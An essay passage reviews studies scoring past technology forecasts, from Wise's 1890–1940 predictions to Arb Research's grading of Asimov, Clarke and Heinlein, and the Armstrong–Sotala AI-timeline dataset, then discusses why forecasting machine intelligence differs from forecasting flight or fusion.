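Studies that score every forecast on a list don't depend on which forecasts became famous. Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) used a list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" by 2000. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected forecasts for 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists judge them. Kott and Perconti contrast their result with the much lower accuracy that Fye and colleagues reported in 2013.

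In 2022 Holden Karnofsky had the consultancy Arb Research score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he wanted people who had thought about the future but were not famous just for having been right about it.

| Scorer | Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Less than half |
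| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technologies 11 or more years ahead | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast in the 1990s for 2020 | 76% |
| Arb Research | Hundreds of predictions by three writers, leaving out ambiguous ones | Nearly half for Asimov and Clarke, about a quarter for Heinlein |

Much of the spread comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast period, so a forecast for twenty years ahead counted only if it came true between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti accepted any system that anyone in the world had built and tested by 2020, and they gave partial credit. They acknowledge that they did not count technologies the forecasters had missed. Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year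 2000”* that there is no record of how likely other experts thought the same 100 innovations were, so nobody can say how good 45 per cent is.

We can still compare the forecasters' results with their stated confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, and calls them hugely overconfident. The judges rated the pervasive use of computers in business among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining among the worst.

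Forecasts about information were much more accurate than forecasts about physical things. In Albright's study, computers and communications scored about 80 per cent, and no other field scored above 50. Kott and Perconti got 87 per cent for sensing, computing and communications, and 65 per cent for weapons, armour and vehicles. This is probably because, as Albright suggested, computing had a steady trend of rising power and falling cost that was easy to extend. Cotra's forecast of the largest training run in 2025 was accurate for the same reason.

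Wise's results are the closest we have to a fair comparison of sceptics and enthusiasts. Predictions that things would stay as they were came true about as often as predictions of change, and technical expertise improved accuracy little or not at all. If this holds more widely, a claim that something cannot happen is weak evidence either way, whereas Clarke took such claims as a sign that the speaker was wrong.

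Karnofsky thinks these records are good enough to make long-range forecasting worthwhile. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu scored a different group and was much less impressed, particularly by people who applied a few big ideas to every subject without knowing the details.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. People had been giving that answer for decades, so most of the early predictions were wrong. The paper also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, a finding other writers often repeated.

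It was a spreadsheet error. As AI Impacts explains in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column that the authors had read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on authority or on some other method. Moravec and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
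|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The differences between the groups don't show that any of them knew more. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it and to publish a date. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but Armstrong and Sotala counted the whole survey as one prediction. A list of published forecasts can therefore be as unrepresentative as a list of famous mistakes, but with too many optimists.

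### Where machine intelligence differs

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who dispute whether AGI will transform society are really disagreeing about the history of technology. This is partly true, since someone who thinks of the Wrights will expect sceptics to be surprised, while someone who thinks of fusion will expect to wait another thirty years. Machine intelligence resembles both flight and fusion. It has an existence proof in the brain, as flight had in birds, and its developers extrapolate from fitted curves, as tokamak designers do.

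The physical projects had goals that anyone could recognise. The Flyer had to leave level ground with a man aboard, and the pile had to keep its reaction going. People who forecast AI have to choose between transformative AI, a Superhuman AI Researcher, full automation and other goals, and a small change of wording can move the answer by decades. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 44 years. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds almost the same, and their figure was 121 years. The questionnaire may explain some of the gap, because the second group had first given dates for a series of particular jobs and may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still.

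AI developers also have no equivalent of k, the number Fermi used to judge how far he had to go. They can measure loss, benchmark scores and the length of tasks a model completes, but no theory gives the value at which any of these amounts to general intelligence. The closest equivalent is r, the strength of the feedback in AI research, which also has a critical value of 1. But nobody has measured r reliably, and even a high r would not show that the goal is reachable.

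Partial success is also worth much more in AI. A pile with k at 0.99 produces no useful power, and a fusion plant that falls just short of break-even sells no electricity. But a model that can do a tenth of a programmer's work is already worth paying for, and the income helps fund the next one, so developers are less likely to run out of money halfway, as Babbage did with his mechanical computer.

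It also makes progress harder to interpret. Yudkowsky points out that a machine's first impressive feats will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, people learned mainly that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought. That explanation becomes less convincing when one kind of model can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems, but it may still be the right explanation for any single result. But frequent results also give forecasters more chances to correct themselves. It took twenty years for Bhabha's forecast to prove wrong, while someone who makes a definite prediction about AI can often find out within months whether it was wrong.
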